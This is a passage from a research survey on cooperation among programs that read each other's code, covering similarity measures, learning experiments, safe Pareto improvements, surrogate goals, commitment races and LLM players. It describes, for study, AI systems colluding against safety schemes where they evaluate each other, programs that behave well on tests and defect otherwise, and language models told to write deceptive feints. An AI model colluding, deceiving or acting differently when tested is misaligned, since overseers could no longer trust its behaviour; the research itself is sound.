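| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

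If Alice lowers her threshold, her policy becomes stricter and differs more from Bob's. Both changes make her policy cooperate less, but only the second affects Bob's. His policy's cooperation therefore falls half as fast as hers at first, and any ratio above a third is enough to make defecting unprofitable. Raising her threshold above 1 wouldn't help her either, because Bob's policy would defect more often and hers would cooperate just as much as before. So it is an equilibrium for both to use a threshold of 1.

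Any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which each policy cooperates with a probability equal to the threshold. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, in which both policies always defect. The players still have to settle on the same threshold, but a small mismatch, such as 0.9 and 1, preserves most of the cooperation. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, by contrast, always defect if they differ by one character.

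More noise doesn't by itself prevent cooperation, because players can double their thresholds if the noise doubles. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium, because no finite threshold guarantees cooperation and a policy that always cooperates would be open to exploitation. When the noise is bell-shaped and cooperating gives the other player only 2 instead of 3, the policies cooperate at most half the time.

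Players might also try to fake a perfect match. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and a fake succeeds with probability *m*. A player who fakes a match and always defects then expects 1 + 3*m*, compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperation is stable only if *m* is at most 2/3.

A measure of difference can in principle support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. Any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium under some measure, which needs only two values. The proof constructs a measure that reports no difference between the two agreed policies and a difference if either player submits anything else. This works like Tennenholtz's comparison of texts and has little to do with similarity. For example, to support an equilibrium in which Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates two-thirds of the time, the measure has to treat their different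 policies as alike and two copies of Alice's policy as different.

More natural similarity measures rule out such unequal agreements in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that a policy never counts as more similar to another policy than to its own copy, that the measure treats both players alike, and that players can look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

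The result depends on these conditions. If Bob's policy sometimes receives a false report that the two policies differ, and Alice's never does, Bob's will occasionally defect while Alice's cooperates. Bob then earns more than Alice because his information is worse. The theorem also requires each action to contribute separately to the payoffs. In games like chicken, where cooperating players must also settle who gives way, similarity can secure cooperation without settling that question.

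### Training networks to use the measure

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tests whether machine learning can reach such equilibria in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating is itself a complex task. One function represents cooperation and another defection. Each policy's action is also a function, and it counts as more cooperative the closer it is to the cooperation function. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gives −5. The policies are neural networks with 8,964 parameters. The measure of difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of inputs, plus noise.

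The networks trained in turns, each adjusting to do better against the other's current version. When they started from random parameters, all 26 runs ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents is beneficial if the opponent does the same, but the best reply to any other kind of opponent is to defect. Training therefore never rewards a network for beginning to cooperate conditionally.

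The result changed when each network first trained separately to do well against exact copies of itself and against random networks, which in this game means cooperating with copies and defecting against the others. This stage took about 30 seconds per network on a laptop. When the pairs then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The researchers also tried 10,000 small random changes to each network in the successful runs, and in all but one of those runs, no change improved a network's payoff.

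However, the preparation had produced almost full cooperation, and the networks quickly unlearned part of it. Random networks are also poor substitutes for the opponents an agent would meet, because a network that can tell its copies from random networks may still fail to recognise an opponent that has learned to defect.

The researchers also tried LOLA, or "learning with opponent-learning awareness", in which each learner considers how its own changes will affect what the opponent learns next. LOLA sometimes found cooperation without any preparation, but it could fail from a different random starting point. The researchers tested 128 combinations of settings and examined some of them further. With the best of these, 12 of 20 runs ended in some cooperation, but the cooperation lasted throughout the final 5,000 steps in only five of those 12.

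### Which decision theory a learner ends up following

As in other program games, players in this model who follow causal decision theory can still have a reason to submit a cooperative policy. A learner that plays against its own copy faces a situation more like Newcomb's problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners whose rewards depend on their overall policy as well as on each action.

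One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving looks worth the extra travel time. But if many self-driving cars were on the road and people knew they always drove carefully, other drivers would cut in front of them more often. Careful driving would then be slower and less safe than it was in the experiment.

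Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, and each cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the other. The learner gets 3*p* on average when it cooperates and 3*p* + 1 when it defects, so it defects more often, whatever the value of *p*. The copy changes in the same way, and the learner's overall average, 1 + 2*p*, falls towards 1. For the same reason, the learner comes to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows the learner's probability of taking each option.

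More generally, they proved that these learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action the learner takes is the best one available given that it follows that policy. Some philosophers regard ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice. The learner compares actions while its policy, and therefore its copy's behaviour, stays nearly the same, so in these cases it ends up doing what CDT recommends even though it does not reason about causes. The would-be security guard in Demski and Garrabrant's example makes a similar mistake by judging a single theft instead of a policy of stealing.

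If the predictor instead guessed each individual action with a fixed accuracy, the learner would find that taking one box is followed by more money on average, and it would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can make its individual choices hard to predict, but someone who has its source code may still be able to work out the probability of each choice.

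Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the man will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot follow this policy, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues saw similar cycles in rock-paper-scissors when the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning.

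Learners that assign values to whole policies behave more like followers of EDT. Such a learner would find that always cooperating with a copy earns 3, while always defecting earns 1. If an overseer assigns the rewards, the overseer's reasoning matters too. In *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considered an agent that maximises its score from an overseer who judges each action by its expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to seek a high score and the overseer may use another to calculate it. Which theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several learning methods that lead to behaviour like EDT's, but leave open whether people can build learners that cooperate with near-copies in complex situations where the players' positions differ.

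### How strong the link has to be

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied learners that do account for how their own settings affect the opponent's behaviour. Each player has one adjustable number, θ. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that increases its own payoff.

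If both numbers start near 0, both players cooperate about half the time. A player who raises her number slightly becomes more likely to cooperate, and the opponent's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, her own cooperation lowers her payoff by 1 and the opponent's raises it by 3. Learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3. This is the same ratio as in the EDT calculation, although here changing her number causes the opponent's behaviour to change.

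For other payoffs, the threshold is (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*), where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Todorov and colleagues used *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *S* = 0, which give a threshold of 3/7, or about 0.43. They simulated 100 values of γ with 20 starting points each, and the learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted threshold.

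Learning can move players towards cooperation even when full cooperation is not an equilibrium. In these simulations, each number had to stay between −5 and 5. When γ is 0.7 and both numbers are 5, both players cooperate almost all the time and each gets about 3. If one player switches to −5, she cooperates only 18% of the time while her opponent still cooperates 82% of the time, which raises her payoff to about 3.9.

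Full cooperation is an equilibrium when γ is 1.5, the value in the main demonstrations, but at that value each player's behaviour depends more on the opponent's number than on their own. If a player changes her number from 5 to −5, she still cooperates 92% of the time, while her opponent defects 92% of the time. The rule that turns numbers into actions makes it almost impossible for her to exploit a cooperator, and she can't change that rule.

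In another experiment, Todorov and colleagues let the learners adjust the rule as well, using small neural networks. Learners that started with a strong link between the players reached high payoffs. Those that started with no link did not reliably develop one, much as similarity-based cooperation is hard to learn from random networks.

### Partial transparency

A measure of difference is only one kind of incomplete information. Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general model of partial transparency, in which each player submits a program from a fixed list. The opponent's program receives a belief, which gives the probability that it is facing each program on the list. The belief depends on the program the player submitted, but two programs may produce the same belief. If the belief always identifies the submitted program with certainty, the result is an ordinary program game. If the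 belief is the same whichever program is submitted, the players are in effect choosing actions in the original game.

Duclaux and colleagues are partly concerned with preventing cooperation. Some AI safety methods rely on AI systems challenging or evaluating one another, and cooperation between those systems could amount to collusion. Designers of these methods might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

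The main theorem concerns players with "undetectable deviations", who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they want. Such a player can switch to the best reply without affecting what the opponent does. If both players have undetectable deviations, the information they receive about each other makes no difference to the outcomes of equilibria in which each submits a single program. These outcomes are exactly those of the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

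For example, suppose Alice knows only how Bob's program behaves on a set of test inputs. Bob can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing can therefore deter him only if his program can't distinguish a real match from a test.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limited proof search. Two programs each got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got −1. Each program had a belief about its opponent's identity, and cooperated if that belief gave a high enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The experimenters called the required probability the program's caution. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removed,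 from 0 to 1.

Researchers calculated the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. With full transparency, there were equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every simulated population reached full cooperation.

At lower levels, cooperation appeared abruptly. In one set of experiments with a caution of 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and those that required certainty cooperated fully only at complete transparency. In a few narrow ranges at low transparency, populations cycled without settling.

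These results depend partly on two matches whose outcomes depend on unsolved questions about proof length. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the opposite answers. Full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

They compared beliefs based on behaviour, meaning how many opponents two programs treated differently, with beliefs based on code, meaning how much editing would turn one program into the other. With a caution of 50%, full cooperation required a transparency of 0.14 for behaviour and only 0.07 for code. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of using code, because the players could choose from only eight programs. If they could write their own, someone could copy nearly all of DupocBot's text and change only the action it takes after finding a proof.

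### What counts as similar

In these models, similarity between agents supports cooperation only if players can't keep it while changing how their agents act. Similarity between labels doesn't meet this condition. For example, suppose each player submits a policy and a number from 1 to 100, and each policy sees the other player's number. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome, because a player can keep a number that gets the other policy to cooperate and submit a policy that defects.

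Simulated populations can still maintain some cooperation with such labels, but it is unstable. Agents that share a label and cooperate with each other become more common until defectors with the same label take over. By then, another cooperative group may have formed around a different label.

The similarity also has to concern the decision at hand. Comparing code could mislead, because agents with almost identical code may differ in the one line that determines their choice, while agents with no code in common may always act alike. Oesterheld, Treutlein and their colleagues instead compare the agents' policies directly, using their thresholds or their networks' outputs, so a change in behaviour affects the measure. Such a comparison would be harder for AI systems that differ in design and face a wide range of situations.

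The models also assume that the information is credible and that the players know how it works before they choose. In Hofstadter's game, nobody measures how similar the participants are, and they have only the letter's assurance that the others are rational too. Changing their answer does not affect what anyone else sees, so a follower of CDT could submit a cooperative policy in the similarity model and still reply D to Hofstadter's letter.

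In practice, agents may have information that falls between these two cases. Oesterheld, Treutlein and their colleagues conjecture that agents could also come to cooperate if they can tell that similar learning procedures produced their policies. That would be useful evidence only if the same procedure could not have produced an agent that had learned to exploit the other.

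## Choosing among many cooperative outcomes

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in equilibrium, but there are usually many such equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones. Suppose a joint project has earned Alice's and Bob's companies $10 million, and each company sends an AI agent to divide the money. Each agent can either insist on $6 million or settle for what it can get. If both insist, the companies lose all of it to a lawsuit. The payoffs are in millions of dollars, with Alice's first.

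| | Bob's agent insists | Bob's agent settles |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent insists | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Alice's agent settles | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each company's minimax payoff is 4, because the worst an opponent can do is insist, and the best reply is to settle. By the folk theorem for program games, every division from 6–4 to 4–6 is therefore possible in equilibrium. But suppose Alice submits a matching program for the even split and Bob submits one that gives him 6. The texts differ, so each program punishes the other by insisting. Both companies get nothing, although either could have had 4 by settling.

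More flexible programs can fail too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this might happen to two AI assistants arranging a meeting, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose each company expects the other to submit a program that settles if it reads that its opponent always insists, and otherwise insists. Each company's best reply is then a program that always insists. If both submit one, both get nothing, because each was mistaken about what the other would submit.

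Both traditions have recognised this problem. Barasz and colleagues list it among their open questions. They write that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot would turn the game into a coordination or bargaining problem but leave open how to solve it. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may aim for an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They think AI researchers have neglected the issue partly because they favour two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other.

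One response is to look for a fair way for the players to share the gains from cooperation. This sense of "fair" is unrelated to whether a decision problem is a fair test of a decision theory.

### Making an unfair demand unprofitable

Suppose Alice considers 5–5 fair and Bob's agent insists on 6. If Alice's agent always gives in, anyone who reads its code will insist on more than 5, but if it never gives in, an honest disagreement about what is fair will leave both companies with nothing.

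Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that Alice's agent should settle with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so he would do better to accept an even split. Alice expects about 4 × 5/6 = 3.33. If agents could make other demands, her agent would accept a demand of *d* with a probability just under 5/*d*, which is about 71% when *d* is 7. In a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky explains that the agent shouldn't try to destroy all of the other side's gains, because the demand could be an honest mistake.

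The rule applies a more general principle from his post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. The later post *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this principle by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

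In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version, in which each player receives what the other considers that player's fair share. If Bob thinks he deserves 6 million, Alice gets 4 million and Bob gets 5 million, so 1 million is wasted, compared with an average of about 1.67 million under Yudkowsky's rule. But Bob gets 5 million however much he claims. Another commenter objected that this gives him no reason to be moderate, and that he would claim more if he had even a slight wish to see Alice lose. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob gets slightly less on average each time he raises his claim.

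The rule deters Bob only if he can predict how Alice's agent will respond, as he can in a program game. An agent that follows CDT or EDT won't keep to the rule unless its code forces it to, because refusing gains nothing once Bob has made his demand. The article *ultimatum game* works through the rule for a split of $10 and says that nobody has derived the rule from a more basic theory of rational choice.

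The deterrent is also weak if Bob can't tell which kind of agent he faces. Suppose most agents are strict and accept a demand of 7 with probability 70%, which gives Bob 4.90 on average. The rest are lenient and accept it with probability 90%, which gives him 6.30. If more than one agent in 14 is lenient, demanding 7 earns Bob more than 5 on average, so the strict agents have to refuse more often to deter him.

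A more basic objection is that the rule takes a fair division as given. An even split looks natural when payoffs are in dollars, but different agents' utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would change which outcome looked equal without changing her preferences. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome. His rule limits the losses when agents disagree about that outcome, but they still sometimes end up with nothing.

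### Replacing a conflict with a milder one

Players can adopt a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on what is fair. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the players would otherwise have played. The players therefore don't need to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann described it publicly in 2017. Oesterheld and Conitzer published the general theory in 2022, for players who have delegates play for them.

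Suppose Alice and Bob could replace the lawsuit with arbitration that costs 6 million and leaves each company with 2 million. Agreeing to arbitrate might backfire, because a cheaper conflict makes insisting less risky. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, switching from a lawsuit to arbitration raises the probability that each agent insists from one-fifth to one-third, and the companies do worse on average.

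The companies can prevent this by telling their agents to treat arbitration as if it left them with nothing. The agents then face the same payoffs as before and have no reason to insist more often.

| | How often each agent insists | Average for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 1/5 | 4.80 million |
| Arbitration, without the instruction | 1/3 | 4.67 million |
| Arbitration, treated as a lawsuit | 1/5 | 4.88 million |

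The improvement doesn't depend on this equilibrium. If both agents were certain to insist, each company would get 2 million instead of nothing. If only one would have insisted, its company still gets 6 million. Clifton's proposal to settle a territorial dispute by simulating a war can work the same way, if both countries bargain as though a real war would follow.

By contrast, the companies might not agree to toss a coin for the larger share, even though each would get 5 million on average. If each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 6 million without the toss and so refuses it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players may claim to expect their favourite outcome whatever they believe.

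The theory assumes that agents never choose strictly dominated actions. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. In the arbitration example, each company must also be able to verify the other's instruction. If Bob suspected that Alice's agent knew arbitration would leave her with 2 million, he would expect it to insist more often.

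A surrogate goal applies the idea to an agent that others might threaten. The agent's designer makes it care about preventing some harmless event as much as it cares about preventing the threatened harm. A threatener can then threaten the harmless event and expect the same concessions. If bargaining fails, only the harmless event occurs. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that this doesn't hurt the threatener, unlike a commitment never to give in. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as an obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other.

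### Selling the cost of a conflict

If the companies negotiated for themselves, they would know what arbitration cost and could not pretend otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a method for this case that doesn't require a milder conflict. The companies first commit to a division of the money for each pair of answers, with the same payoffs as in the original game. Each company then secretly writes "insist" or "settle" on a piece of paper.

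If both write "insist", they collect the $10 million instead of going to court and pay all of it to an outside investor who has bought the right to it. Each company still gets nothing in that case, so its incentives don't change. If the investor expects both to insist one time in 25, as in the original equilibrium, this right is worth $400,000. The companies split that price equally, which raises their average from $4.8 million to $5 million each, the highest equal payoff available.

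The sale must not affect how the companies play. They therefore can't make other commitments before it, the investor can't influence them, and they don't learn the price until afterwards. The investor is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Letting players commit to paying each other made safe improvements much more common than they were under earlier methods. In a related paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how to choose which game a group of agents will play. They use assumptions about how outcomes in different games correspond to compare the games without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach.

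One objection is that the players still have to choose among safe improvements. Two forms of arbitration might both be better than a lawsuit, but if one leaves Alice with 3 million and Bob with 1 million, and the other does the reverse, the companies may not agree on either. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the "SPI selection problem" in 2022. In the experiments, allowing payments tended to make the problem harder because players had more ways to redistribute the gains.

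Another objection is that a company expecting arbitration may choose a more aggressive agent in the first place. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The instruction keeps a given agent from becoming more aggressive, but it doesn't stop its owner from replacing it. If both companies chose their agents with the real cost of arbitration in mind, they could end up back at an average of 4.67 million.

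### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory is for players who don't know how their delegates will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether players who have beliefs about each other's programs would also choose safe improvements. In their model, each player submits a program that contains an ordinary default program. Each submitted program first computes what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

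DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as with the default program alone, as long as the player is certain that opponents won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. Because two programs may propose different improvements, they let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the opponent chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to select an efficient outcome from the overlap.

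Suppose both default programs insist. Alice's program accepts any outcome that gives Bob exactly 4 million and Alice between 4 and 6 million. Bob's accepts any outcome that gives Alice exactly 4 million and Bob between 4 and 6 million. The only outcome both programs accept is 4 million each, which the agents could reach by throwing away the remaining 2 million.

Each company then gets as much as if it had given in to the other's demand. More generally, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In this example, the efficient outcomes range from 6–4 to 4–6, so each company is guaranteed 4 million.

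Alice can offer this fallback without rewarding Bob for insisting, because he could have had 4 million by settling. If she also offered 5–5, Bob might no longer accept 6–4, in the hope of getting 5 million. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be improved in general, because there are always beliefs that lead players to stop at this point. The players lose some money this way, but they don't have to agree on which division is fair.

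The value of the guarantee depends on the game. If an agent could demand the whole 10 million, giving everything to one company would also be efficient. Each company's lowest efficient payoff would then be zero, so the guarantee would be worthless.

The result assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously, and that the programs can read each other's code, recognise this format and use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that requiring a shared rule creates no new conflict of interest, because players can adjust their sets to get the same results under any rule. They compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

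The more doubtful assumption is that Alice is certain Bob won't respond to her fallback offer by bargaining harder. In his agenda, DiGiovanni defends this by imagining that Alice withdraws the offer if Bob bargains harder, which would defeat Bob's purpose. But DiGiovanni concedes that the program in the paper makes the offer unconditionally, which "invites exploitation", and that the program needs to be reworked. Agents might also respond to the mere fact that someone uses safe improvements, without examining the details.

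Bob may also worry that Alice's original demand was higher because she expected him to accept a fallback. For example, she might demand 60% whether or not he accepts it, but would have demanded only 50% if she had known from the start that he wouldn't. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers think agents should also rule out this effect of Alice's expectations, and he leaves open whether they need to.

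### Commitment races

If one company can commit before the other, it has an advantage. If Alice's agent irrevocably commits to insisting and Bob's agent sees this in time, Bob's best reply is to settle, and Alice gets 6 million. Bob could do the same to her, so each side has a reason to commit first. In this situation, called a commitment race, both get nothing if both commit to insisting before seeing what the other has done.

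DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying the other side's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict. The race to commit first also discourages careful thought, since an agent that waits to learn about its opponent may lose to one that commits immediately.

If agents can predict each other, one can commit first without committing earlier in time. *Ultimatum game* describes one agent that proposes a split of $10 and another that can rewrite itself to refuse anything below $9. If the proposer would give in to such an agent, the other agent has a reason to become one. But the proposer could rewrite itself too, and neither has an obvious way to commit "logically first". Under Yudkowsky's approach, the proposer would offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so the demand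 would earn no more than $4.95 on average.

This makes an early commitment unprofitable against an agent known to follow the rule. But Bob may expect Alice to give way and commit before he learns her policy. The rule has then failed to deter him, and if she refuses with a probability of 1/6, both may lose everything.

Renegotiation could limit the damage. If both agents had committed to insisting but also to accepting the fallback in case of conflict, each company would still get 4 million. But a hasty commitment might leave out this option. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval, to keep it aligned. If a war between AI systems left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for that case.

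The order of commitments may matter too. According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. He also reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't require simultaneous commitments, though he says this needs more checking.

### Private information

So far, both companies have known all the payoffs. Suppose instead that Alice has a rival offer worth 5 million, which she would lose by making a deal with Bob. Bob doesn't know about it and insists on 6 million. Alice turns down the remaining 4 million and takes the rival offer, so Bob gets nothing. Both would have preferred a 6–4 split in Alice's favour.

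Alice could show Bob the rival offer, but the document might also contain business secrets that he could use against her. DiGiovanni and Clifton addressed this kind of problem in 2023 with programs that disclose private information conditionally. Alice could write a program that reveals the offer only if Bob's program is committed to an agreed response and won't exploit the secrets. They proved a folk theorem that gives conditions under which players who make such commitments can reach efficient outcomes in equilibrium, even though they start with private information.

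Conditional disclosure can therefore prevent failures that occur because one side doesn't know the other's position and disclosing it would be dangerous. It works only for information the other side can verify, and it comes too late if Bob has already made an irrevocable demand. It also doesn't solve the equilibrium selection problem. Once Bob knows about the rival offer, any division that gives Alice more than 5 million and leaves something for him is better for both than no deal, but they still have to choose one. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could be combined with safe Pareto improvements, but they leave this to future work.

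## Experiments with language models that read each other's programs and strategies

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong for programs that could read each other's source code. Each of the 21 programs played every other once and had ten seconds to choose a move. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, writes that attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played at random. The original results confirm that the top three played this way, though the winner was more likely to defect than cooperate. But because each pair played only one round, the rankings depended a lot on luck. In a rerun that averaged the results of 100 tournaments, the original winner came third, behind two programs that did use their opponents' code.

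Neither of those two cooperated much. One defected in every match of the original tournament. Its author had designed it to copy opponents that could reproduce their own code correctly, and had expected many more such opponents. The other cooperated only with three programs that always cooperated. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran its code risked running out of time and scoring 0 instead of 1. The delay improved the program's rank but not its score. A contest for rank gives players a reason to hurt each other that the Prisoner's Dilemma does not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* cites Mennen's tournament and discusses what to do with the results of such contests.

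The entrants had to write code that could analyse any program an opponent might submit, which is very hard. Language models can read unfamiliar code without a special method for each kind of program, so researchers have begun to use them as players.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to check the answers. In one version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string so that a model couldn't recognise "tit for tat" by its label.

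| Model | Correct, original names | Correct, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Every model that could answer either with or without step-by-step reasoning did better with it. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

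The test leaves out the hardest part of a program game, the circularity of two programs reading each other. Its opponent always cooperates and doesn't read anything. Predicting a match between two programs like FairBot is a different kind of problem, and most of the computer scientists who tried it failed.

### Writing programs under different instructions

In their next experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs that played against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. Both copies then saw the results and each other's program, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

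The models received one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes one.

The instructions affected the programs, according to classifications by another model, GPT-4o. Models given the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied its logic. Those told to deceive attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to often use feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader. However, they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Players of every type generally did best against the cooperative players, which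 lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round of writing, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need to read code. The models themselves still read their opponents' programs, and GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the programs written from the second round on showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

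The results are weak evidence about program equilibrium in games played once, because each match had ten rounds. Reciprocity produced most of the cooperation that would have to come from reading code in a single-round game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. The researchers call the results approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three types of author, not every program a player could submit.

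### Improving programs in turn

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came to the same idea from reinforcement learning in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent trained in the usual way is a neural network with millions of parameters, which another agent can't interpret. The researchers therefore had a language model write each agent's policy as ordinary code, which another model can read.

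The method holds one player's program fixed while the model rewrites the other player's program to do better against it. The players then swap roles. After each attempt, the model receives written feedback on the payoffs and whether the code runs correctly. This feedback replaces the numerical adjustments that train a neural network.

Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents on a grid gather food together. In a coordination game, a good joint outcome is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it, so these results don't show that the method would find cooperation where each player is tempted to defect. In earlier experiments with similarity between neural networks, training each player in turn against the other from random starting points led to mutual defection. Programs written by a language model might avoid this,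 because the model can propose a conditional strategy directly instead of reaching it in small steps.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass argues that if a language model has to interpret the opponent's program anyway, the program might as well be a description in plain English. In his game, a dictator either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all, and can read the recipient's strategy before deciding. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the dictator's strategy implied.

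Each unit is worth less the more a player already has. By Glass's formula, sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. The ratio is three in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, so Glass's game is more favorable to cooperation.

Nine strategies played in both roles against every strategy, including themselves.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
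|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
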